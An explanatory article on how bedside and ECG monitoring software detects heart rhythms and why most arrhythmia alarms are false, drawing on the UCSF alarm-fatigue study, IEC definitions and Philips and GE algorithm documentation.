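# When clinical monitoring alerts misread heart rhythms and other signals: errors, alarm fatigue and human oversight

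## What is a monitoring alert, and what counts as a misreading?

A monitoring alert is a message that software in a medical device sends when a patient's measurements seem to need attention. The software runs in bedside hospital monitors, electrocardiogram machines, recorders that patients wear at home and devices implanted under the skin. The body signals it analyzes are faint and easily disturbed, and many alerts are wrong or useless. Staff must work out which ones deserve a response. A large share of these alerts concern heart rhythm, and the arguments about them are hard to follow without some knowledge of the electrocardiogram.

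### The ECG and its rhythms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A normal heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse from the sinus node, a patch of cells in the right upper chamber. The P wave appears on the tracing first, as the impulse spreads over the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex follows as the impulse activates the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. It is a sharp deflection that lasts about 80 to 100 milliseconds in an adult. The rounder T wave appears as the ventricles recover for the next beat. Doctors call this pattern, with a P wave before each QRS complex, sinus rhythm. The QRS complex is usually the most prominent feature of the tracing, and monitoring software counts each one as a heartbeat.

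The width of the QRS complex also helps show where a beat started. An impulse from the atria travels through fast-conducting fibres and produces a narrow complex, while a beat that starts in a ventricle spreads more slowly through the muscle and produces a wide one. But a wide complex does not always mean that the beat started in a ventricle. In bundle branch block, one of the fast pathways fails to conduct, so every beat is wide even when the rhythm is normal.

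A lead is one view of the heart's activity, computed from a particular set of electrodes. Lead I is the voltage between the right arm and the left arm, lead II between the right arm and the left leg, and lead III between the left arm and the left leg. A disturbance at one electrode can therefore spoil some leads and leave another clean. A standard diagnostic ECG has twelve leads, and bedside monitors usually have fewer. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), more than 2.5 million in 31 days. The monitors computed seven leads from five electrodes, but the bedside screen displayed only two of those leads.

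The table below lists the rhythms that come up most often. For atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia, ventricular fibrillation and asystole, the last column gives the UCSF monitors' alarm definitions, as Drew and colleagues report them.

| Rhythm | What happens in the heart | What the software detects |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | The atria quiver and pass on impulses at random intervals | Irregular timing of QRS complexes, with no P waves before them |
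| Premature ventricular beat | A ventricle fires before the next normal beat is due | An early, wide QRS complex |
| Ventricular tachycardia | The ventricles drive the heart at a fast rate of their own | Six or more ventricular beats in a row, at 100 a minute or faster |
| Ventricular fibrillation | The ventricles quiver and pump no blood | Coarse waves without QRS complexes |
| Asystole | The ventricles have no electrical activity | No QRS complex for about 5 to 6 seconds |
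| Paced rhythm | An artificial pacemaker triggers the beats | A brief electrical spike before the QRS complex, which is wide if the device paces a ventricle |

These rhythms differ widely in urgency. Ventricular fibrillation and asystole are forms of cardiac arrest, and the patient dies within minutes without treatment. Atrial fibrillation can persist for years, and single premature beats occur in healthy people. The term "ventricular tachycardia" covers both a lethal emergency and a harmless run of a few beats. The practice guideline that Drew and colleagues cite does not recommend antiarrhythmic treatment in hospital for episodes shorter than 30 seconds.

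### Alarms, printed diagnoses and predictions

A bedside monitor raises an arrhythmia alarm when its software recognises an abnormal rhythm such as those in the table. It raises a limit alarm when a measured value, such as heart rate, blood pressure or blood oxygen saturation, goes above or below a set threshold. A limit alarm involves no pattern recognition, but its threshold may not suit the patient. One UCSF patient with persistent atrial fibrillation had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute. The nurse could have raised the upper limit of 130 but did not, so the patient's usual heart rate kept setting off the alarm.

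Technical alarms concern equipment problems, such as a loose electrode, a disconnected cable or a signal too noisy to analyse. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), which writes the international standard for medical alarm systems, divides alarm conditions into only two groups, technical and physiological. The physiological group includes both arrhythmias and limit violations.

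Technical alarms can make up most of the alarms on a ward, and the problems that cause them can stop a monitor from detecting an arrhythmia. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* counted 6,571 alarms on one surgical ward, of which 71.5% were technical, mostly from detached ECG leads and oxygen sensors. On the UCSF monitors, a short burst of artifact (a disturbance that does not come from the heart) produced a silent text message. If the artifact continued, the monitor sounded an "Arrhythmia Suspend" alarm and stopped analysing the rhythm, so it could not detect even a lethal arrhythmia.

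Hospitals can partly choose how an alarm reaches the nurse. By default, these monitors signaled atrial fibrillation with a silent message, but UCSF changed this to a single beep. Because the same software can report the same detection as a line of text in one hospital and a sound in another, counts of "alarms" from different hospitals are hard to compare.

Two other products of medical software are easy to confuse with bedside alarms. One is the diagnosis that an ECG machine prints on a standard 12-lead recording. The machine analyses a few seconds of signal and prints a statement such as "atrial fibrillation" for a clinician to confirm or correct. It does not continue monitoring the patient afterwards. A wrong diagnosis does harm through the medical record and the treatment based on it, whereas a bedside alarm error does harm by interrupting staff needlessly or failing to alert them.

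The other is the predictive score, which combines vital signs, laboratory results and similar data to estimate a patient's risk of, say, developing sepsis in the coming hours. An asystole alarm describes the patient's current state, so a clinician can refute a false one by looking at the patient. A sepsis score of 20% is a prediction that one patient's outcome cannot prove wrong, because the patient may or may not develop sepsis at that level of risk. Researchers can only judge such a score over many patients.

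### How an alert can fail

A false alarm is an alarm for an event that did not happen. Drew and colleagues show an example in which the monitor reported ventricular tachycardia. Six of the seven leads show a fast, jagged pattern that resembles a dangerous arrhythmia, but lead III shows normal sinus rhythm, and the patient's arterial pressure wave is undisturbed and at the normal rate. Lead III does not use the right-arm electrode, so the researchers inferred that a right-handed patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen did not routinely display lead III, so a nurse who relied on the screen could easily have made the same mistake as the software. According to the IEC, the number of false alarms is the leading reason people disable alarm signals.

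A missed alert occurs when the software raises no alarm for a real event. For example, if a patient goes into ventricular fibrillation while prolonged artifact has suspended the rhythm analysis, no arrhythmia alarm will sound. The only warning will be the earlier technical alarm about the signal.

A nonactionable alarm needs no response from staff, whether or not it is true. One example is an alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of ventricular beats at 50 to 100 a minute. The alarm may be correct, but the guideline advises no treatment, and in one UCSF recording the patient's arterial pressure did not change when the rhythm began or ended. The hospital had still set this alarm to sound two beeps.

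Researchers use the word "actionable" in different senses. In an amendment to its standard, IEC (2020) calls an alarm actionable if a panel of experts would agree that someone must act, within the time that the alarm's priority implies, to prevent harm. Under this definition, examining the patient or correcting a badly chosen limit counts as acting, but false alarms and alarms about something the nurse already knows are never actionable. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, use a narrower test for their intensive care data. Staff must have carried out a treatment to counter the patient's deterioration, and an examination or a new limit does not count. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* uses "nonactionable" only for alarms that describe the patient correctly. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite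 earlier work in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable. That may well be right, but any such figure depends on the definition used.

An undelivered alert is one that a device generates correctly but that never reaches the person who should act on it. According to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice, the manufacturer Covidien wrote to customers in January 2026 about its Vital Sync system, which relays bedside alarms to staff elsewhere. A customer had reported that the "SpO2 No Pulse" alarm from the bedside monitor's oxygen sensor was not reaching the remote system.

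The IEC standard covers this kind of failure. It distinguishes between alarm systems in which each component confirms that the message has reached the next one and systems that pass on information without guaranteeing delivery. A one-way pager is in the second group and must carry a warning not to rely on it to receive alarms.

### Measuring accuracy when events are rare

To measure accuracy, researchers divide a recording into readings, for example strips of ten seconds, and compare the software's output with what really happened in each. Let TP be the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed events, and TN the number of event-free readings without an alarm. Then:

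- Sensitivity, the share of real events that the software detects, is TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity, the share of event-free readings in which the software correctly stays silent, is TN / (TN + FP).
- Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is TP / (TP + FP).
- False alarm share, the share of alarms that are false, is FP / (TP + FP), or 1 minus the positive predictive value.

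Some papers, including one by Drew and colleagues, use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false. Statisticians normally use that term for 1 minus specificity, which is a very different number.

The false positive rate, in the statistician's sense, can be very different from the share of alarms that are false. Suppose software with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks 1,000 short readings, one of which contains a real event. On average, it raises 0.95 true alarms and about 10 false ones, which is 1% of the other 999 readings. About 9% of the alarms are therefore true (0.95 / 10.94), so the false alarm share is 91% even though the false positive rate is 1%.

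Nothing has gone wrong with the software here. The trouble is that event-free readings outnumber real events by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the larger group swamps a high success rate on the smaller one. If p is the proportion of readings that contain an event, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The next table applies it to 1,000 readings, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

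| Real events per 1,000 readings | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.095 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.95 | 0.1 | 90% |

Making more of the alarms true depends mainly on specificity. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because software that caught every real event would still raise about ten false alarms for each true one. For even half the alarms to be true, the chance of a false alarm in an event-free reading has to be about as small as the chance of the event itself, which is very small for asystole on an ordinary ward. The first three rows also show that the same software can have a very high positive predictive value among very sick patients and a very low one among healthier patients, so a value measured in one unit does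 not apply to another.

Continuous monitoring adds to the number of false alarms because it gives the software so many chances to err. A day contains 8,640 ten-second readings, so software with 99% specificity would produce about 86 false alarms per patient per day. This is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster in restless patients and in those with unusual ECGs. A manufacturer can make the software require stronger evidence before it sounds an alarm, but the software will then usually miss some real events as well. Manufacturers have a strong reason to accept a great many false alarms, because a missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient, whereas a false alarm sends a nurse to the bedside unnecessarily.

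Finding out which alarms were true also takes work. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*, an analysis of alarm logs, does not report a positive predictive value, because the logs do not record whether an alarm was true or whether treatment followed. Drew and colleagues had experts examine the stored signals. An asystole alarm counted as true if the patient's arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same time, or if the medical record documented an arrest. It counted as false if, for instance, any of the seven leads showed a QRS complex. This method measures the share of alarms that were false but not the sensitivity, since the experts looked only at moments when an alarm had gone off. Finding missed events would mean searching the rest of the recording too, which takes far more work.

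People who depend on a source this unreliable may respond to it too little or trust it too much. Alarm fatigue is a reduced or slower response to alarms after exposure to many that are false or nonactionable. IEC notes that in the extreme case people don't respond at all. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of examining the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both commission errors, where people follow a wrong output, and omission errors, where they overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it.

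## How does software turn a heart signal into an alert, and where does it go wrong?

Most bedside monitors process the ECG in much the same order. The software filters the signal, finds each QRS complex, sorts the beats by shape and timing, checks the sequence of beats against a list of rhythm rules, and gives any resulting alarm a priority. Errors carry forward, so if the software misses a beat early on, every later step works from the wrong heart rate.

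Philips' 2019 note *Arrhythmia monitoring algorithm* describes these steps for the company's monitor/defibrillators, which combine a heart monitor with a device for shocking the heart. The UCSF monitors came from GE Healthcare. In *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* (2015), Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues, who worked for GE, date the monitors' software to 2003, ten years before the UCSF recordings.

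### Filtering the signal

The Philips software samples the ECG 8,000 times a second, which is fast enough to catch the narrow electrical pulses of a pacemaker. QRS detection requires far less detail, so the detector uses 125 samples a second. Before detection, the signal goes through two filters in parallel. The detection filter removes slow drift and muscle noise and shrinks the P and T waves to make the QRS complexes stand out. Because this distorts the shape of the complexes, a classification filter that distorts it less prepares a separate copy of the signal for the sorting step.

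A filter separates signals by frequency, so it cannot remove a disturbance at the same frequency as a heart rhythm without removing the rhythm too. In the UCSF recording of a patient who was probably brushing their teeth, the movement also disturbed the breathing signal, and the monitor displayed a respiratory rate of 162 breaths a minute. If that figure reflects the speed of the patient's arm, the movement repeated 2.7 times a second, which is about as fast as the heart often beats in ventricular tachycardia.

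Comparing leads works better. In another UCSF recording, the signal kept cutting out in six of the seven leads, which set off a false ventricular tachycardia alarm. Only lead II, which does not use the left-arm electrode, stayed clean, so Drew and colleagues could trace the fault to that electrode.

### Finding the heartbeats

Jiapu Pan and Willis Tompkins published the classic QRS detector in 1985. It keeps frequencies of roughly 5 to 15 cycles a second, which contain most of the energy of a QRS complex. It then calculates the slope of the signal, because a QRS complex rises and falls much more steeply than a P or T wave. Next, it squares the slope, which makes every value positive and exaggerates the steepest parts. Finally, it averages the result over a moving window of 150 milliseconds, which turns each complex into a single hump.

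The detector counts a hump as a heartbeat if its peak is above a threshold, which it keeps updating:

threshold = N + 0.25 × (S − N)

S is the running average height of the peaks the detector counted as heartbeats, and N is the running average height of the other peaks. The threshold is a quarter of the way from N to S, so if S is 100 units and N is 20, the threshold is 40. If no beat appears for 1.66 times the usual interval, the detector searches the gap again with half the threshold, in case it missed a small beat. It also ignores any peak within 200 milliseconds of a beat, because the ventricles cannot fire again so soon.

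The Philips detector has a similar design. After each QRS complex, it waits 192 milliseconds and then picks the largest peak in a moving search region. The threshold depends on the noise nearby, the time since the last beat and the average height of recent R waves (the upward peaks of QRS complexes). Further tests of height and timing reject P and T waves.

These tests don't always work. A T wave usually peaks more than 192 milliseconds after the R wave, so the waiting period alone does not exclude it. In some patients, such as those with too much potassium in the blood, the T wave can be as tall as the R wave in every lead. Philips warns that the software may then count the T wave as a premature ventricular beat and raise a high heart rate alarm. If it counted every T wave, a patient with a heart rate of 70 would appear to have a rate of 140. In a clinical blog on ECG software, McLaren (2022)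 describes the same double counting in the machines that print 12-lead diagnoses.

### QRS complexes that are too small to count

Suppose a patient's heart is beating normally at 75 beats a minute. The QRS complexes measure 0.3 millivolts (mV) in the limb leads, which are computed from the arm and leg electrodes, and 0.9 mV in the chest lead. The monitor's detector requires 0.5 mV in the limb leads, so it counts none of the complexes. After six seconds, the software reports asystole, although the heart has beaten seven or eight times and each beat produced a large QRS complex in the chest lead.

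Drew and colleagues found that a QRS complex was visible in at least one lead during most of the false asystole alarms from real monitors. Severe obesity, fluid around the heart and bundle branch block can all make the complexes small. Under the US standard for cardiac monitors, a device should not detect a QRS complex smaller than 0.15 mV. But this is a minimum, and according to Drew and colleagues, manufacturers choose higher thresholds, such as 0.5 mV, and may require the complex to reach that size in more than one lead.

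The way software measures a complex can make it seem smaller still. A complex that rises 0.3 mV above the baseline and then falls 0.3 mV below it measures 0.6 mV from peak to trough but only 0.3 mV from peak to baseline. Drew and colleagues say the standard recommends measuring from peak to trough. Philips' *Surveillance des arythmies*, a French note on a version of the software that can use two leads, says this version measures from peak to baseline.

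If manufacturers lowered the threshold, the software could mistake P waves for QRS complexes when the atria keep beating after the ventricles have stopped. In complete heart block, impulses from the atria no longer reach the ventricles. If the ventricles do not start a rhythm of their own, the ECG shows regular P waves with no QRS complexes. The patient has no pulse, but software that counts the P waves as heartbeats will display a normal heart rate. The table compares our patient with one whose ventricles have stopped and whose P waves measure 0.12 mV.

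| Detection threshold in the limb leads | Beating heart, QRS complexes of 0.3 mV | Stopped ventricles, P waves of 0.12 mV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mV | Counts no beats, false asystole alarm | Counts no beats, true asystole alarm |
| 0.15 mV | Counts every beat, no alarm | Counts no beats, true asystole alarm |
| 0.1 mV | Counts every beat, no alarm | Counts P waves as beats, no alarm |

A threshold of 0.15 mV works for both patients, but it would not be safe on its own because a normal P wave can be as large as about 0.25 mV. Philips therefore sets the minimum at 0.15 mV or one-fifth of the average R-wave height, whichever is larger. An R wave of 1.5 mV gives a minimum of 0.3 mV, which excludes normal P waves. But for our patient with small complexes, one-fifth of the 0.3 mV R-wave height is only 0.06 mV, so the minimum stays at 0.15 mV and a P wave of 0.2 mV could exceed it. The software therefore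 also compares each candidate with earlier P waves and checks whether three candidates in a row are all P waves.

Philips still advises staff to choose a lead with complexes above 0.5 mV. The size of the tracing on the screen is a poor guide, because enlarging the display doesn't change the signal that the detector uses. A nurse may therefore see tall complexes when the software counts none.

Using more leads should also help. GE Healthcare's *Maximizing Arrhythmia Detection with the EK-Pro Arrhythmia Algorithm* says the company's software analyses leads I, II, III and a chest lead, whether or not the screen displays them. It does this partly to find beats that are not visible in every lead. The UCSF monitors ran an older version of this software and still missed such beats. This could be because the software requires a complex to be large in more than one lead, but GE does not say whether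 it does.

The researchers' accounts of the patient with the most alarms at UCSF differ on the size of the complexes in the chest lead. Drew and colleagues write that the complexes were small in the limb leads but large enough in the chest lead that software using every available lead could have avoided the false alarms. Pelter and Drew (2015), in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue*, write that the complexes were small in all seven leads, including the chest lead. They were much taller at two other positions on the chest (V3 and V4), to which a nurse could have moved the electrode. If the later account is right, better use of the existing leads might not have helped this patient.

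The number of false alarms also depends on the software's settings. Kaski and colleagues ran GE's 2012 software, which adapts its threshold to small complexes, on the UCSF recordings. It produced 66% fewer false alarms than the 2003 version. But when they switched the old software to its high-sensitivity setting for ten patients with small complexes, the difference shrank to 18%. They also excluded 24 patients with pacemakers or bundle branch block, who had produced 81.3% of the false alarms, so the comparison provides little evidence about patients with those conditions.

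### Sorting the beats

After finding a beat, the Philips software measures its height, width, area and timing, and labels it as normal, ventricular, paced or questionable. To do this, it needs an example of the patient's normal beat, so it takes the first 15 clean beats and selects the shape that is most frequent, narrowest and on time.

The software then groups similar beats into "template families", up to eight per lead. It overlays each new beat on the stored shapes and measures the difference. A beat that matches a family gets that family's label. The software labels a new family ventricular if at least five of its first nine beats have the ventricular label.

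Grouping beats of the same shape into families saves the software from classifying every beat from scratch, but if it wrongly labels a family as ventricular, later beats of that shape get the same wrong label. The software keeps checking the family label against its measurements of individual beats and reclassifies the family if they often disagree. Staff can also make it relearn the normal beat. Philips warns them not to do this while most of the patient's beats are ventricular, since the software could then store an abnormal beat as the normal one.

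Bundle branch block makes normal beats look ventricular. If the block is constant, the software can in principle learn the wide beat as the patient's normal one. But if it comes and goes, the blocked beats differ from the stored shape, and Philips says the software may label them ventricular. The UCSF monitors also made this mistake in patients who already had the block.

In one of these patients, Drew and colleagues could see a P wave before every QRS complex, at a constant interval, in all seven leads. A trained reader would take this as strong evidence that the beats came from the atria. The Philips software looks for a P wave in a 200-millisecond window before each beat, but it does not analyse the wave's shape. Philips concedes that a monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a ventricular beat from one that started higher in the heart and travelled by an abnormal route.

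The choice of lead also affects how the software sorts beats. *EK-Pro*, a 2015 GE paper by Sitzman, Kaski and colleagues, shows a ventricular tachycardia that clearly changes the shape of the beats in leads I and III but not in lead II or the chest lead. When staff set GE's software to analyse a single lead, it uses lead II by default, so it could miss an arrhythmia like this one. But adding leads can also add noise. In an example from Philips, noise in the second lead could spoil the classification of beats that are clear in the first.

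### Patients with pacemakers

Pacing a ventricle also produces wide beats, so the software has to recognise paced beats by the pacemaker's electrical pulses. The Philips software finds these pulses and removes them from the copy of the signal it analyses, so that the QRS detector does not count them as heartbeats. It labels a beat as paced if the pulses come at a consistent interval before the QRS complex.

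Some monitors detect pacing pulses only if staff have switched on pacemaker mode. At UCSF, staff had done so for only a third of the patients who needed it. In one patient without it, the monitor did not register the pacing pulses and classified a run of normal paced beats as accelerated ventricular rhythm. The default setting varies even within one company's range. Philips' Intrepid defibrillator has pacemaker mode on by default, whereas its MRx and DFM 100 have it off. On GE monitors, pacemaker detection is always on with some measurement modules, but staff may need to switch it on with others.

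The opposite error is much more dangerous. *ST/AR Arrhythmia Algorithm*, from a Philips manual, warns that a monitor can mistake pacing pulses for QRS complexes when it first encounters them. A pacemaker keeps sending pulses after the heart stops responding, so the monitor could display a steady heart rate during a cardiac arrest.

The manual suggests setting the low heart rate limit at or slightly above the pacemaker's basic rate. An alarm then sounds when the patient starts to need pacing, so staff can check that the monitor is reading the paced beats correctly. External pacemakers are even harder for the software to handle, because their stronger pulses can stop it from detecting asystole.

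### Turning beats into named rhythms

The software then applies rules to the labelled beats. The UCSF monitors, for example, triggered a pause alarm after three seconds without a QRS complex and classified a gap of about five to six seconds as asystole. The Philips defibrillators report asystole after four seconds.

The UCSF monitors used the heart rate to name the alarm for a run of ventricular beats. For six or more beats, the cutoff between accelerated ventricular rhythm and ventricular tachycardia was 100 beats a minute. Three or more beats at 50 a minute or slower counted as ventricular bradycardia.

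These rules can turn an error in sorting beats into a false high-priority alarm. Suppose a patient with bundle branch block has a normal heart rhythm throughout, but the software wrongly labels every beat as ventricular. While the patient rests with a heart rate of 65, the monitor reports accelerated ventricular rhythm and, on UCSF's settings, beeps twice. If the patient sits up and the rate rises to 105, the monitor reports ventricular tachycardia and sounds its highest-priority alarm.

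Ventricular fibrillation needs a different method because it has no QRS complexes to count. The Philips software has a separate detector for smooth waves of 2 to 10 cycles a second, and it raises an alarm if they last for four seconds. Movement can produce waves in this range. In one false ventricular fibrillation alarm at UCSF, six leads showed jagged waves at more than 400 a minute, or about seven a second, but lead II showed a normal rhythm at 94 beats a minute.

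Software detects atrial fibrillation mostly from the timing of heartbeats. GE Healthcare's *Atrial Fibrillation Detection for Patient Monitoring*, from 2011, describes a detector that takes the intervals between normally shaped beats three at a time and looks up in a table how likely each sequence is during atrial fibrillation. It also searches for P waves and for repeating patterns in the intervals, either of which counts against atrial fibrillation. The detector is meant to raise an alarm within two minutes of the start of the arrhythmia.

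Premature beats can make this method report atrial fibrillation by mistake. Those from the atria usually have a normal, narrow QRS complex, so the detector includes them, and several of them make the timing irregular. The P-wave search should show that the atria are still beating normally, but P waves are small and noise can hide them. McLaren notes that ECG machines also mistake sinus arrhythmia, a harmless variation in the timing of normal beats, for atrial fibrillation.

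GE tested its detector on 108 hospital patients, and a cardiologist judged 24 alarms to be true and one false. GE counts 30 alarms in total but does not explain the other five. On 33 recordings chosen by GE to include irregular rhythms, the detector found 16 of 18 episodes of atrial fibrillation.

Other monitors analyze atrial rhythms less closely. Philips' *ST segment and arrhythmia monitoring* (2022) describes the company's software as "a ventricular oriented algorithm". On Philips defibrillators, quivering atria can produce waves above the detection threshold, and the software may count these as beats and raise a false alarm.

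### Setting the priority and suspending the analysis

A patient's signals can trigger several alarms at once, so the monitor ranks them. Philips groups related alarms into a chain, with the red alarms for asystole, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia at the top, in that order. Yellow alarms for heart rate limits and frequent premature beats are further down. A more serious alarm replaces a less serious one. Staff cannot turn off individual red alarms, but turning off all ECG alarms silences both the red and yellow ones.

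Technical alarms rank below red and yellow alarms. The software raises a technical alarm called "Cannot Analyze" if it has labelled beats as noisy or questionable for more than two-thirds of the last 30 seconds. So if noise sets off a false ventricular tachycardia alarm, which is red, that alarm takes precedence over the "Cannot Analyze" alarm that would have pointed to the noise.

If artifact continues, the software may stop analysing the rhythm, as the UCSF monitors did. GE says its software stops only when there is artifact in all the leads it analyses, and resumes once the signal recovers. Sitzman and colleagues describe a patient in pain after heart surgery, with artifact in most of the leads, whose heart then stopped. They argue that software that did not keep monitoring the clean leads might have missed the event.

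Philips is less clear about what happens. It says in its note that a "cannot analyze" condition stops arrhythmia monitoring until someone corrects the problem, but also that an arrhythmia alarm will override an active "Cannot Analyze" alarm. This implies that at least some analysis continues. Philips recommends a quick response either way.

### How neural-network readers differ

Unlike the software described so far, which follows rules that engineers wrote, a neural network learns from examples. Philips' *The role of Artificial Intelligence in transforming cardiac diagnostics* (2024) describes the usual method, supervised learning. Developers train the network on large amounts of data that people have labelled with the right answer, then test it on separate data.

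A typical network for ECGs takes the raw voltages as input. Ten seconds of one lead at 250 samples a second is a list of 2,500 numbers. The early layers slide short filters along this list to pick out features such as steep slopes, and later layers combine these features over longer stretches. The final layer gives each rhythm a score, for example 0.93 for atrial fibrillation. During training, a program repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developers then choose the score at which the device will raise an alert.

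Such a network doesn't need a fixed voltage threshold or a rule about beat width. If the training data include enough patients with small QRS complexes or bundle branch block, it can learn to read their heartbeats correctly. But it can't recover information that the signal doesn't contain. If toothbrushing spoils every lead it receives, a network may report ventricular tachycardia, as older software does. Choosing the score that triggers an alert still means trading false alarms against missed events.

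The training labels are a new source of error. The four nurse scientists who judged the UCSF alarms had special training, but pairs of them judging the same 300 alarms still disagreed on about 5%. The lead investigator settled those cases, but a developer with less time might not. People labelling recordings from only two leads could also repeatedly mistake artifact for ventricular tachycardia. The network would then learn the mistake, and a test using the same people's labels would count its wrong answers as correct.

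Software can also do badly on patients and devices unlike those it learned from. Drew and colleagues compare their UCSF recordings, which have seven leads at 240 samples a second, with MIMIC II, an earlier collection of intensive-care data with one to three leads at 125 samples a second. The patients with labelled alarms in MIMIC II all had a pressure sensor in an artery, and Drew and colleagues say that such patients are sedated and move less. A network trained on their data would have few examples of movements such as toothbrushing, so it might do badly on a ward where patients are awake.

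Older software that learned from data has the same weakness. GE built the probability table in its atrial fibrillation detector from the MIT-BIH database, a standard collection of ECGs from portable recorders. Sitzman and colleagues point out that this database and another standard one together contain only 61 hours of recordings. They say results on such databases do not reliably predict how software will perform in acute care.

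A neural network also does not explain its output. Philips' conventional software can display the label it gave to each beat, so a nurse who knows that the patient has bundle branch block and sees every wide beat labelled as ventricular can easily see why the alarm was false. A network that outputs only a score for ventricular tachycardia does not provide this information. Researchers can calculate which parts of the signal affected the score most, but highlighting a QRS complex does not show whether its width, its timing or noise on top of it was responsible.

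## How often are bedside heart-rhythm alarms false?

Drew and colleagues found that 88.8% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked at UCSF were false. Similar checks at two other hospitals gave 42.7% and 77%. Much of the difference comes from which types of alarm were checked, because some types are nearly always false and others are usually true. All three sets of alarms date from before 2018.

### What the UCSF researchers counted

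The UCSF recordings cover the 31 days of March 2013 in five adult intensive care units with 77 beds. The units treated general medical and surgical, cardiac and neurological patients, and the researchers included all 461 of them. Over 48,173 hours of monitoring, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, or about 53 per patient per hour:

- 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms, of which 854,901 were for premature ventricular beats, alone or in short runs
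- 791,632 technical alarms
- 612,927 limit alarms

About 85% of these were silent text messages. The other 381,560 made a sound. Drew and colleagues report this as 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or roughly one every eight minutes. They evidently divided by the average number of occupied beds, 65.9, so the figure is per patient.

The researchers judged the accuracy of only six types of arrhythmia alarm, which the hospital considered important enough to sound. These types produced 12,671 alarms, about 3% of the audible alarms and 0.5% of all alarms. The 88.8% figure therefore does not cover alarms for low oxygen, heart rate limits or atrial fibrillation.

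Those other alarms can be a heavy burden even when they are correct. The patient with persistent atrial fibrillation whose heart rate hovered just above the limit set off 15,296 atrial fibrillation alarms and 15,433 high heart rate alarms in six days. None of these count towards the 88.8% figure, but at UCSF's settings all of them would have sounded, making up about 8% of the month's audible alarms.

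### How four nurse scientists judged the alarms

The four judges had doctoral training and clinical experience with monitors. They took a ten-week course in reading ECGs and a three-hour course on the study's rules. For each alarm, they looked at ten seconds of all seven ECG leads and then at the other signals, such as arterial pressure and the pulse wave from the oxygen sensor. They could scroll backwards and forwards if ten seconds was not enough.

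The rules differed by alarm type. A ventricular tachycardia alarm counted as true if, for example, the arterial pressure dropped at the same moment or the atria and ventricles were beating independently. It counted as false if the patient's usual beats continued at their usual timing in any lead, or if the supposedly ventricular beats had the same shape in all seven leads as the patient's existing bundle branch block.

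The judges could decide 94% of cases from the seven leads alone, and they left only 15 alarms unclassified. The table gives their results.

| Alarm type | Alarms | Patients | True | False | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 19 | 107 | 51 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | 792 | 113 | 260 | 531 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 183 | 502 | 3,352 | 86.8% |
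| Pause | 2,239 | 140 | 272 | 1,963 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 99 | 224 | 4,135 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 39 | 40 | 1,219 | 96.7% |
| All six | 12,671 | 250 | 1,405 | 11,251 | 88.8% |

Mistakes by the judges are unlikely to explain the high share of false alarms. Pairs of judges disagreed 5% of the time. Even if 5% of all 12,671 alarms were true but had been judged false, about 84% of the total would still be false. A bias shared by all four judges is harder to rule out because the same lead investigator trained them.

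UCSF had also set its monitors to sound an alarm for pauses and accelerated ventricular rhythm, which the manufacturer's default settings would have reported as silent messages. These two types make up just over half of the judged alarms. Without them, 85% of the judged alarms are false, so UCSF's choice added many audible alarms but did not change the false share much.

### What made the alarms false

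Most of these alarms came from clean recordings. The judges rated the signal as good in 74.9% of cases, meaning that the heartbeats were clearly visible in all available leads with little or no noise, and as poor, meaning too noisy to analyse, in only 8.5%. Poor signals were more common among false alarms (9.3%) than true ones (0.9%), but only a small minority of false alarms had them.

The remaining 16.6% or so had moderate noise. These ratings may understate the effect of movement, because Drew and colleagues think that a brief movement in an otherwise good recording caused many of the false alarms. If that is right, fresh electrodes and better skin preparation would not have prevented those alarms.

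Heartbeats that the monitor failed to detect were a major cause of false alarms for asystole (a stopped heart) and pauses. The researchers could see a QRS complex in at least one lead during 469 of 518 false asystole alarms (91%) and 1,786 of 1,903 false pause alarms (94%).

Wide QRS complexes caused many of the false ventricular alarms. The sample included 41 patients with bundle branch block and 48 with a paced ventricular rhythm, together up to 19% of the total. Staff had left pacemaker mode off for most of the patients who needed it, so some of these errors were due to setup as well as software.

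### True alarms that needed no treatment

Few of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms called for treatment either. The judges confirmed 502, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 25 lasted at least ten seconds and 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which the practice guideline recommends treatment.

All 12 long episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, three of whom had do-not-resuscitate orders, and only one of the six survived to leave hospital. Excluding the 334 alarms from the patient with the implanted device, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 signalled an episode of 30 seconds or more. A nurse who ignored these alarms would nearly always have been right not to treat the rhythm, but would eventually have missed a life-threatening episode.

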